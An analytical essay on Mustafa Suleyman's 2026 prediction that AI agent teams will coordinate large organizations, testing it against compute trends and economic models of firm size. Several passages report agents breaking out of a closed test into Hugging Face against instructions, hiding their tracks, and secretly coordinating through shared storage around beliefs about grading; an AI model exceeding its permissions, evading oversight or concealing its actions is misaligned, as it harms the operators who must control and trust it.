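# Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI agents will coordinate the work of large organizations within three years

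## What Suleyman predicted and how the prediction can be tested

Mustafa Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own AI models. He co-founded the British laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and joined Microsoft in 2024. On 12 February 2026 the Financial Times published a 21-minute video interview with him by its editor, Roula Khalaf, and Melissa Heikkilä wrote the newspaper's article on the conversation. Suleyman predicted that AI would do most of the tasks of office professionals within 12 to 18 months, and that teams of AI systems would coordinate the work of large institutions within two or three years. The press focused on the first forecast, which it was still repeating in May, and commented far less on the second, although the second is more ambitious.

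Suleyman's second forecast is that AI will coordinate work across an organization, which managers, assistants and project leads now spend much of their day doing. For example, a legal department with software that drafts contracts still needs people to decide which contracts to draft, tell the finance department what the other side agreed to, and notice when the sales team has promised a delivery date the factory cannot meet.

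### Agents and systems of agents

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it pursue a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the job is finished or the agent stops. An agent assigned to chase an unpaid invoice might look up the customer, read the earlier letters, send a reminder and set a date to check again.

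At each step, a model's instructions, documents and record of earlier steps must all fit in its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. No context window can hold all of a large company's files, so a person or a program has to select what each agent sees.

A multi-agent system puts several agents to work on one job and lets them pass work and information between them. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent or an ordinary program that splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Suppose a customer has not paid because the goods arrived broken. The accounts agent needs that information from the customer service agent, and one of them, or a person, must decide whether the customer still owes the money. The two tasks have a dependency, meaning that neither can be done well without regard to the other. Coordination is the management of such dependencies.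 It differs from competence, which is how well an agent does a task on its own, because a competent agent can still send a well-written reminder for an invoice that the company should have cancelled.

### Two readings of the February interview

The outlets that reported the interview quoted only a fragment of the coordination forecast and paraphrased the rest, so its scope has to be inferred from their summaries. The fullest account is TechFinitive's *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026*. Suleyman used "professional-grade AGI" to mean AI that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as good as people at most things.) He said an "organisational AGI", which would sit above teams of these systems, was "coming into view in the next two or three years' time". TechFinitive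 took him to mean a network of models that could run a company or an institution. *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the video, similarly reports that he defined organizational AGI as coordinated teams of AGIs able to run large institutions.

Other outlets reported a milder prediction. According to TechSpot, he expected agents to handle the workflows of large, complex organizations more efficiently, which they still struggled to do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties* gave a still milder version, in which agents would grow more autonomous and fit better into institutional systems "over the next several years".

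The prediction can be read weakly, to mean that agents will handle the workflows of large organizations better than they did in February 2026, or strongly, to mean that coordinated teams of AI systems will be able to run large institutions. The window for both readings is February 2028 to February 2029, two to three years after the interview. Almost any progress by then would satisfy the weak reading, and anyone could have predicted it. The strong reading is the one worth checking because it could easily turn out false.

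The strong reading is also probably what he meant. The term "Organisational AGI" suggests more than better workflow software, and the two accounts that kept his vocabulary both describe systems that run institutions. But his wording also allows a weaker claim, since such systems could come into view well before they work. In TechFinitive's account, he also said that the agents would make decisions but would "seek input from humans". So even under the strong reading, people would still answer questions and give approvals while AI systems move the work from one stage to the next.

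### What the claim inherits from the task forecast

Organizational AGI, as Suleyman described it, consists of professional-grade AGIs working together, so his forecast about institutions depends on his forecast about tasks coming true, or nearly so. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as predicting human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", with most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people "fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The step from competent individual agents to coordinated institutions would then take six months to two years.

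He gave no separate argument for that step in any of the published accounts. The forecasts overlap for one of his four occupations, project management, because its tasks are largely coordination. An AI that had fully automated those tasks would already be doing a good part of what he predicted for the later date. Nicole Kobie of TechFinitive granted that project management involves plenty of data shuffling, but objected that it also involves talking to people in person and working out where the bottlenecks are. She made a similar objection to his evidence from software engineering, where agents write much of the code but people still design, debug and release it, which she pointed out are major parts of the job.

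Suleyman also predicted a smaller milestone. Three years earlier, in his book *The Coming Wave*, he had proposed what he called a modern Turing test, in which an AI is given $100,000 and must invent a product, build a business around it and turn the money into $1 million. He told Khalaf that he expected models to pass during 2026. Passing would be evidence about coordination, because the business would need purchasing, marketing and sales to fit together. But the AI would build that business from scratch to suit itself, whereas a hospital or an insurer already has decades of incompatible databases, thousands of employees and rules about who may approve what.

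### The compute argument

Suleyman bases his confidence mainly on the growth of computing power, according to Angelo's Fortune article *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. By Suleyman's count, it rose a trillion-fold over 15 years, and in the February interview he expected it to rise another thousandfold in the next three years. In an essay for MIT Technology Review on 8 April, he said it rose from about 10¹⁴ operations for early systems to more than 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2026. climateerinvest's *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) reproduces part of the essay.

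He set out the link from compute to ability most clearly in June, on Decoder, a podcast of the technology site The Verge. In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* he described "log-linear hill climbing": every tenfold increase in compute moves models up their benchmarks, or standard tests, by a roughly constant amount. Written as a formula, that is

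S = a + b · log₁₀ C

where S is the score, C the training compute, a a constant and b the number of points that a tenfold increase buys. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps and adds 3b.

Suleyman's growth figure is open to doubt because, by his own numbers, it requires growth to accelerate. A trillion-fold rise over 15 years averages a factor of about 6.3 a year, which would produce a rise of about 250-fold in three years. The thousandfold rise he predicted for that period needs a factor of 10 a year.

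In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Doubling every nine months would multiply quarterly sales of computing power by 16 in three years. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, from November 2026, Epoch reported growth in the capacity to run agents on all the chips sold to date. Three years at that rate would multiply this capacity by about 97, but Epoch expects the rate to fall.

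Neither estimate measures the largest training run, which Suleyman's prediction was about. A laboratory's largest run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if the laboratory buys a larger share of that supply, uses a larger share of its own chips for the run, or trains for longer. But to get from 16 to 1,000, these methods together would have to provide another factor of about 60. A laboratory that already uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run can gain at most a factor of ten by using the rest. A thousandfold increase by early 2029 looks high unless chip production speeds up again.

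Models could still improve a good deal even if Suleyman is far off about the hardware, because the gain in the formula grows with the logarithm of compute. With 16 times the compute instead of 1,000 times, the gain is 1.2b instead of 3b, or 40 percent of the predicted improvement from less than 2 percent of the predicted compute. If compute grew at its historical pace, the gain would be 2.4b.

It is harder to tell whether better models will coordinate better, because the formula describes one model taking one test. More computing power makes it possible to run more agents at once, but more agents also produce more work that has to fit together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that tests of AI working alone give an incomplete picture, and that economic transformation depends on agents crossing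 thresholds of coordination as well as skill. Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, so the argument comes partly from an AI insider.

On Decoder, Suleyman said Microsoft was building a system that could improve "against any objective that we choose", using practice environments in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts. If he is right, laboratories could train models to coordinate work. The interviewer, Nilay Patel, objected that code is a special case because it either runs or crashes, while a judge does not check a legal brief that way. Suleyman replied that assessing the quality of code also takes judgment. He added that chatbots had become good at conversation by learning from enormous numbers of real exchanges, even though conversation has no automatic check either.

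That reply is fair for conversation, where a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and gets a reaction within seconds. Running an institution offers far fewer trials, because a reorganized purchasing department may need a year to show whether it works, and by then prices, staff and suppliers have changed as well. Laboratories can simulate companies and score agents inside them, and that training may carry over to real companies. But this is a separate assumption, and growth in training compute does not establish it.

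### What he said later in 2026

Patel read the February quotation back to him in June and asked whether he stood by the timeline. "No, no, no," Suleyman answered. "Hold on a sec." He said he had been referring to tasks, which are components of a job, and that automating them makes the work faster without necessarily removing the role. The technology press took this as a retreat. Okemwa (2026) described a reversal in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, grouped him with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had moderated their own warnings about jobs the month before.

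Suleyman had indeed said "tasks" in February, although few listeners would have guessed that lawyers would remain in place after their tasks were "fully automated." His correction also had little to do with organizations. A remark later in the same conversation is more relevant to the coordination forecast. He said of current agents that "they're domain-specific," meaning that people use them for chat, or for coding, or for images. Coordinating a large organization requires working across many domains.

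Suleyman said in that interview that his AI assistant reads his email, his messages and the changes to shared documents, then produces a daily briefing with proposed actions that is better than his chief of staff's. Gathering information across an organization is coordination work, but Suleyman still has to act on the briefing. In June 2026 his superintelligence team, one of the best-equipped AI teams in the world, was also relying on people to coordinate its work. He said the team plans in cycles of six to eight weeks, puts each small squad under a "directly responsible individual", and spends a week together in person at the end of every cycle.

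By September, Suleyman's tone had changed to one of warning. Young (2026), in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI has reached a "watershed moment"*, reported that he told the podcast *The Rest Is Politics: Leading* that agents had become able to coordinate with one another "reasonably autonomously, if not completely autonomously" within the previous three or four months. He said this had led to hierarchy, structure and specialisation of work. His example was an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Agents in what should have been a closed test broke into the site against their instructions and, by his account, covered their tracks.

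If that description is accurate, agents can divide labour without a person planning it, which the strong reading requires. But the setting was very different from a company. Intruders share one technical goal and know when they have reached it, while a company's departments have conflicting goals, such as low stock and fast delivery, and somebody with authority has to decide between them. The incident also weakens the forecast in one respect, because an institution can hardly let agents run its affairs if they hide what they do.

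Suleyman updated the task forecast on 7 December, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco. He said models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, called this slightly looser than February's forecast. "Most, if not all" had become "many, if not most", and the latest date had moved from August 2027 to some time in 2028. The new forecast was stronger in one respect, since models would now exceed human performance rather than match it. Suleyman also said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system", and that models would become "incredible planners" and decision makers with judgment and taste.

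None of these later statements gives a new date for organizational AGI, so the February one stands. But the date for tasks has slipped, and if they may take until the end of 2028, only two months remain before the deadline for institutions. Either the step from tasks to institutions is much shorter than his February timetable suggested, or the date for institutions should have moved too.

### Interests, critics and defenders

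Microsoft would profit if this forecast came true, and to some extent if its customers merely believed it. Suleyman said on Decoder that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. In the February interview, he used "professional-grade AGI" as the name for something Microsoft meant to sell to such companies. He also said that Microsoft would train its own frontier models and depend less on OpenAI. OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the company needed "gigawatt-scale compute" for this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put Microsoft's expected capital spending for the fiscal year at $140 billion, a sum that worried investors.

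Microsoft has since moved its sales effort towards whole organizations. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) covered the pitch in November, and the company has built products for managing agents. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Microsoft Wants to Sell Software Subscriptions—to AI Agents*, describe another part of the plan. Companies usually pay for business software per employee, so a customer that replaced employees with agents would buy fewer subscriptions unless the agents needed them too. Microsoft's commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and few people have a better view of how large companies store and move their information than the executives of the firm that hosts it.

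Views differ even within Microsoft. The Decoder noted in February that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects the automation of existing mental work to bring new and more demanding tasks.

Suleyman's record as a forecaster is mixed. In an earlier podcast, covered in The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*, he expected mostly autonomous AI within two years but thought that consistent action would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power. In 2023 he had said that hallucinations, the confident errors of language models, would be largely gone by 2025. When Khalaf asked him about that prediction, he stood by it, which Kobie found hard to believe. As a reason for scepticism, she also cited Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. That example is now weaker, because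 Infobae reported in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that Amodei's own company had passed the mark. Like many failed predictions in this field, his forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the date and breadth.

Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, made a different complaint in a comment published by UTS (2026). He argued that predictions like Suleyman's rely on vague words, and found that "superintelligence" and "professional tasks" referred to fairly routine things such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. This objection is a more serious problem for the coordination forecast than the poor record is. Forecasts that miss their deadline can still come true later, but if the wording is vague, nobody can tell whether they have.

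Other critics relied on evidence available in February. Angelo cited a study by the research organization METR in which AI tools made software developers take 20 percent longer on their tasks, and a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found only marginal gains among lawyers and accountants. Those findings concern individuals using older tools, so by the end of 2026 they provide little evidence either way about organizations.

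Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, raises a more current objection based on what executives at many companies tell him. They describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but who cause strain and infighting because the rest of the firm has no way to absorb what they produce. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) attributes much of this to AI being "a single-player technology", in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI each, he writes, has 10,000 private accounts and no organizational advantage. His account supports Suleyman's view that individual systems are powerful, but it is evidence against assuming that coordination will follow automatically.

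The best case for the strong reading starts from the idea that intelligence has usually been collective. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model, and compares this with earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the emergence of multicellular organisms. On that view Suleyman had the order slightly wrong, because coordination would arrive with general ability, and perhaps produce it, instead of following a year or two later. The analogy makes the outcome plausible but gives little evidence about when it would happen. The paper also says that people must learn how to orchestrate and govern such societies, and institutions do not usually learn such things quickly.

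### Four tests

Setting the criteria in advance addresses Davis's complaint about vagueness. The strong reading will have come true if all four of the following statements hold by February 2029.

1. Agents assign and reconcile work across departments. They decide which part of the organization does what, and when sales and production hold incompatible plans, agents find the conflict and settle it within limits that people have set. An agent that runs one department's routine very well does not meet this test.

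2. People no longer relay the work between agents. Employees may still approve a payment or answer a question, since Suleyman allowed for human input. They do not copy one agent's output into another agent's instructions, or explain to the finance system what the legal system has just done. His own daily briefing falls short here.

3. Cost and error are no worse than under human managers. The cost includes computing, the time people spend on checking, and the repair of mistakes. The comparison has to be with the same kind of work under ordinary management, because an agent system can look cheap as long as someone else corrects it.

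4. All of this happens in ordinary large organizations, such as insurers, hospitals, manufacturers and ministries. AI companies have unusual staff, mostly digital work and early access to the best models. Success there would show that the thing is possible, while Suleyman spoke of an AI to suit "every institution, organisation and person on the planet".

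## Why coordination limits the size of organizations, and what AI could change

A large organization spends much of its effort making separate pieces of work fit together. Suppose a manufacturer is about to launch a phone-controlled heating controller. Engineering is finishing the design, legal is checking the contracts and the claims on the box, finance is setting the price, and sales is promising delivery dates to retailers. The launch can fail even if all four departments do good work. If engineering switches to a more expensive radio chip, the price may no longer cover the cost. If the battery lasts eight months in tests, the company can't advertise a year of battery life on the box.

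The idea that coordination means managing dependencies comes from Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994). This takes people's time, and some kinds of dependency take more than others. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* describes sharing, where several activities need the same resource, and fit, where people separately make pieces that must work together, like the engine and body of a car. Sharing is easier to manage. If two products need the same testing laboratory, the company can serve them in order of arrival or by priority. Fit is harder because no such rule can show whether the battery, the price and the contract agree. Someone has to compare them, and do it again after every change.

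### Markets, links and layers

The manufacturer could in principle employ almost nobody and contract out each piece of the launch to an engineering consultancy, a law firm or a sales agency. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies do not work this way because markets cost money to use. A buyer has to discover prices, negotiate terms and enforce agreements. A firm replaces many of those bargains with instructions, but instructions also have costs, which rise as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until organizing one more piece of work inside costs as much as buying it outside.

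Communication accounts for part of the inside cost. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, made the classic calculation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If each of n people may need to talk to every other, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Four department heads form 6 pairs, 20 people on the launch form 190, and 200 people form 19,900, about 105 times as many pairs for ten times the staff. No real company uses every link, but the count explains why people in a big one can't all settle everything with each other.

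Companies usually respond with a hierarchy. In a 2000 paper, Luis Garicano explained hierarchies as a way to save experts' attention. Lower-level employees deal with common problems and refer only the ones they cannot solve to their superiors or to specialists. A sales representative can answer a retailer's routine delivery questions and send an odd liability clause to the lawyers, who would get little else done if every question reached them. But whoever refers a problem has to summarize it, and summaries leave things out. The representative may forget to mention that the retailer wants the clause because last year's model overheated.

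AI could make contracts cheaper, carry more messages, or do some of the summarizing that managers do now. These changes do not all affect the size of organizations in the same direction, so it helps to have a model in which coordination can change while everything else stays fixed.

### A model that separates competence from coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) built such a model in *Organizing Intelligence*. The model formalizes their argument that tests of AI working alone are incomplete. Their example has fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing. Six are writers, with the same skills reversed. The other two are coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 in each task but are good at helping others work together.

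The competence of a firm, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills in coding (a) and writing (b):

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, although the ordinary average of 9 and 1 is 5. A coder and a writer together average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5. The controller launch is similar, since a superb device with a useless contract is worth little.

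Coordination enters when the firm grows. With m workers, output per worker is

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

where F is total output, φ is a constant that Imas and colleagues set at 7/4, and y is the average coordination ability of the firm's members.

The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work so that people can specialize. It rises quickly at first and then flattens toward a limit of e^(7/4), or about 5.75, because m/(1+m) cannot exceed 1. The term (1+m)^y is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work. Dividing by 1+m reflects that each worker has to spread their attention over more people as the firm grows. Together, the last two terms make (1+m)^(y−1), which shrinks as the firm grows whenever y is below 1.

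For six coders with a coordination of 0.75, the gain from dividing work is 4.48 and the gain from colleagues is 4.30. Splitting attention divides the product of these gains by 7, leaving 2.76. Multiplying that by a competence of 1.8 gives about 5.0 units per coder, compared with 3.6 for a coder working alone. In a firm of twelve, each coder produces 4.8 units, so twelve coders produce more as two firms of six.

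Output per worker peaks where the remaining gain from specialization just balances the loss of attention. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best size:

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination (y) | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 × L |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 × L |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 × L |

The best size for a firm does not depend on competence, so doubling L doubles everyone's output without making the firm larger. Better coordination raises the best size much faster than it raises output per worker. As coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best size grows 29-fold while output per worker only about doubles. When coordination is high, output per worker also falls rather slowly as a firm moves away from its best size. At 0.99, a firm of 16 or 17 workers produces only about 6.5 percent less per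 worker than a firm of 174. Competition would still favour the larger firm in the model, but in practice a small legal or political obstacle could outweigh that advantage.

When y is exactly 1, output per worker approaches 5.75 times L but never reaches it. When y is above 1, output per worker never stops rising as the firm grows, because workers gain more from additional colleagues than they lose in attention. The rise can be slow. At a y of 1.05, output per worker is about 41 percent higher in a firm of a million agents than in a firm of a thousand. But in a large enough market, one giant firm can still undercut all the others. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". They add that regulation, rival AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a real economy from ending up with a single firm.

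Tests of individuals can mislead. The two human coordinators would score lowest of the fourteen on any test taken alone, but when they join the twelve specialists, total output rises from 165 to 182. Each coordinator then earns 2.41 in the model's units, up from 0.70 when working alone. A laboratory that selected AI models by their scores on separate tasks could therefore reject the one that would manage best.

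### Four kinds of AI in the model

Imas and colleagues add AI agents that a firm can copy without limit at a fixed computing cost. They compare four combinations of competence and coordination in an economy with one very large market and one small one.

| Kind of AI | Competence | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human at every task | At least the human average, below 1 | AI firms have about seven agents. All fourteen people keep their jobs at lower wages |
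| Supercompetent AI | Above every human at both tasks | At most 1 | AI firms still have about seven agents. Human coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market. About half of the human coordination work disappears |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human at both tasks | Above every human and above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Specialists find work in the small market, coordinators find none |

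Suleyman's two forecasts, competence first and coordination later, correspond to movements along different columns. If competence arrives alone, people who coordinate become more valuable relative to everyone else, because each of them improves the output of many very capable agents. In the example a coordinator earns 0.48 and a specialist 0.39, whereas before AI the specialists earned far more. Such a company would have very capable software and would compete for good project managers. Suleyman's forecast about tasks could therefore come true in full even if his forecast about organizations failed completely.

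However, Suleyman's prediction does not require AI to cross the threshold of 1. People already run very large institutions, and in this model they are well below that threshold. Agents would only have to coordinate about as well as people do, or somewhat worse if they were cheap enough. Imas and colleagues give an example in which AI has a skill of 4 in both tasks and competes with balanced human teams whose competence is 5. One agent costs as much as the lowest wage a person will accept. When AI coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human firms, and employment among specialists falls from twelve to zero at once. The winning AI firm has about eleven agents. A small improvement in coordination can therefore lead AI to replace people long before giant firms appear.

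### Why current systems fall below the threshold

Imas and colleagues place current AI well below 1. They cite experiments in which groups of agents often fail and adding agents helps little or even reduces performance. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that agents trained to work as a group easily fall into working independently, and that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs.

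The most direct evidence comes from Ord, who estimated in 2026 that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At a power of 0.6, doubling the number of agents raises output by about 52 percent, instead of doubling it. Putting Ord's range into the formula for the best team size gives two to five agents, though that result is only illustrative because it relies on the invented value of φ. Ord's measure also leaves out speed, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge, and firms often add agents to finish sooner. If the controller has to reach the shops before winter, twenty agents may still be worth paying for even if they waste half their effort.

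In September, Suleyman cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that agents could coordinate, but *Organizing Intelligence* cites it as evidence of the opposite. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and posted 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined the intrusion. The agents had organized themselves around false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and they neglected their assigned tasks. Both interpretations can be right. The agents were evidently able to work together, but a company needs them to work together on the company's tasks. The model uses a single number for coordination to represent both abilities.

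### What the model assumes

Imas and colleagues repeatedly describe their scenarios as consequences of assumptions and "not empirical forecasts". They call the formula for output per worker "a little 'ad hoc'", and the skills, wages and prices in the example are invented. In the model, 100,000 people would be the best size for a company only if its coordination were about 0.99998. Real companies grow large by building departments and layers, which the model represents only through y.

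The formula also guarantees the finding that competence doesn't affect the size of firms, because it multiplies competence by a separate factor for size. In practice, competence and size are hard to separate. If the legal agent misreads the controller's specification, engineering, sales and finance all have to redo work, and more departments mean more rework. Agents that made fewer mistakes would reduce this rework and allow larger organizations even if they cooperated no better. That possibility favours Suleyman's prediction, since some of the progress on tasks would then count as progress on coordination.

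Another simplification may make the model too favorable to Suleyman's prediction. The model uses the average coordination of a firm's members, so one excellent coordinator can make up for several poor ones. But a launch may depend on the worst coordinator instead. If the finance agent is never told that engineering changed the chip, the launch can fail even if everyone else communicated perfectly.

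Whether AI can exceed a coordination of 1 is "an empirical question", according to the paper. It might do so because copies of one model process information in the same way, can share their complete working notes, and can pursue a common objective, whereas people have to compress what they know into a meeting or a memo and have their own careers to consider. But an agent still has to read the notes it receives, and its context window is finite. If twenty agents each send everything to all the others, they avoid summarizing but again have to communicate across all of Brooks's 190 pairs.

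### Organizations made of agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, examined more closely which limits on human firms might disappear. Koh also co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, so the two works don't independently support each other. People communicate slowly and cannot put everything they know into words. Most would also rather not work, so firms spend money on supervision and incentives. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their developers could in principle design them not to shirk.

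Agents might also make growth cheaper for a firm as it expands. Their work generates data that a developer can use to improve them, and every copy in the firm can then receive the improvement. A human firm also learns from experience, but it has to teach each new employee separately. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organizational costs have little effect until they reach a threshold, at which point a few large firms active in many industries suddenly replace many specialized ones.

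The claim about shirking is the weakest part of this case. Employers have a fair idea of what a person they hire wants, but Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing, because developers cannot write down everything they care about and cannot inspect the result of training. Firms might spend the money they save on supervising lazy employees on checking what their agents are doing. Agents may also cheat in ways that people cannot detect, so only other agents could supervise them.

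Another problem is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. If four employees independently estimate how many controllers will sell, their errors partly cancel out. Four copies of one model may all overestimate, and their agreement will look like confirmation. When many firms use the same model, the errors can spread through an economy. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes.

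Unwritten rules also matter, because no contract or job description covers everything. Employees fill the gaps with a sense of what colleagues expect, and they do favours because they will need favours later. A lawyer stays late to approve the controller's packaging, and the next month the engineers make time for the lawyer's question about a patent. Agents trained to maximize one number, such as customers served, have no reason to do such favours. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need shared norms, and records or some kind of money to repay one another.

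Hadfield and Koh also discuss the order in which people and agents should make decisions, which affects how much human approval Suleyman's organizations would need. In a model by Zhong, each reviewer in a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. The chain works best when reviewers are ordered by the ratio of the first probability to the second, with the highest ratio last. A reviewer who corrects 50 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of sound decisions has a ratio of 50. One who corrects 60 percent and spoils 5 percent has a ratio of 12, and should go earlier. Hadfield and Koh expect that people will usually come last for now. If agents become less likely to spoil sound decisions, the same rule would put agents last or remove people from the chain.

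### The case for larger organizations

Organizations won't necessarily grow even if agents reduce the cost of coordination. Coase compared the cost of coordinating inside a firm with the cost of using the market, and AI could reduce either one.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect the inside cost to matter more. Their chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume reconsiders the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning could not work because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is short-lived or hard to put into words. For example, a regional sales manager knows which shops pay late and which buyer is about to leave. Headquarters doesn't, so decisions that depend on this knowledge should stay with the manager.

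Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both parts of this reasoning. It can turn local knowledge into data by learning from transcripts, sensors and sales records, and it can process much more of that data in one place. They express the second effect as a condition. Let N be the number of local units and K the number that headquarters can take into account at once. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and α the share of the value of that effort, when working with headquarters, that the manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if

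λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Suppose the manufacturer has 100 sales offices and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 of them, centralization is sure to be worthwhile when joint direction makes local effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. Centralization may still be worthwhile below these values.

As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how companies used earlier information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, how much to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and more than 40 percent by the time the chapter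 was written.

These cases show that better information can move decisions to the centre, but they concern repetitive decisions about similar shops. A product launch happens once, and the important facts may not be recorded anywhere. The national figures are even harder to interpret, because retail became concentrated for several reasons. Research cited in the chapter also finds that firms with heavy spending on information technology grew mainly in sales, not in staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list exceptions to their own argument, including rare situations with little data, decisions that must be made in milliseconds, laws that require a human decision, and periods of turbulence in which people on the spot react faster.

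Their own model also suggests that managers might learn less about their local markets if headquarters can extract what they know. A manager who owns the shop and the knowledge has a good reason to study the neighbourhood, because the benefit remains even if relations with headquarters break down. That reason weakens once headquarters can extract the knowledge and use it without the manager. AI that observes the market directly could collect some of the missing information, such as prices and stock levels, but would probably be worse at learning what a buyer says over lunch.

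### The case for smaller organizations

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They imagine work organized like an hourglass. At the top, a person states a goal to an interface that adapts to the request. At the bottom, many small specialized agents from different companies compete to do the work. Between them, a thin layer of shared rules, called a protocol, translates the goal into permitted actions and checks the results. The manufacturer would no longer need large legal or marketing departments, because it could buy contract review or market research one job at a time.

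Klein and Wieczorek start from Brooks's count of connections. If every pair of n software systems needs its own connection, the number of connections grows in proportion to n². With a shared interface, each system connects once, so the number grows in proportion to n. Fifty systems would need 50 connections instead of 1,225. Klein and Wieczorek infer that assembling work from many suppliers can become cheaper than keeping it in one firm.

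Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the same arithmetic to argue for larger firms. In their chapter, a headquarters replaces n(n−1) links between local managers, counting each direction separately, with n links to the centre. Any hub reduces the number of links, whether it is a head office or a technical standard that no one company owns, so the saving does not determine whether organizations will be large or small. That depends on who controls the hub and what work remains once everything is connected.

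For Klein and Wieczorek the remaining work is mainly verification, meaning checks that the results are correct and permitted. They write the cost of verifying one task as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where k is the number of suppliers involved, q is the fraction of them whose work must agree with the others', and b and d are constants. The first part covers checks on each supplier's work alone. Its exponent γ must be below 1, which means that the cost of checks grows more slowly than the number of suppliers, because the same tests can be used again. The second part covers consistency between suppliers, and it grows with the square of their number.

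Suppose b and d are both 1, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1. With four suppliers, the separate checks cost 2 and the consistency checks cost 1.6. With sixteen suppliers, the separate checks cost 4 and the consistency checks cost 25.6. A small amount of dependence makes collaborations among many suppliers expensive, even though every supplier connects through the same convenient interface.

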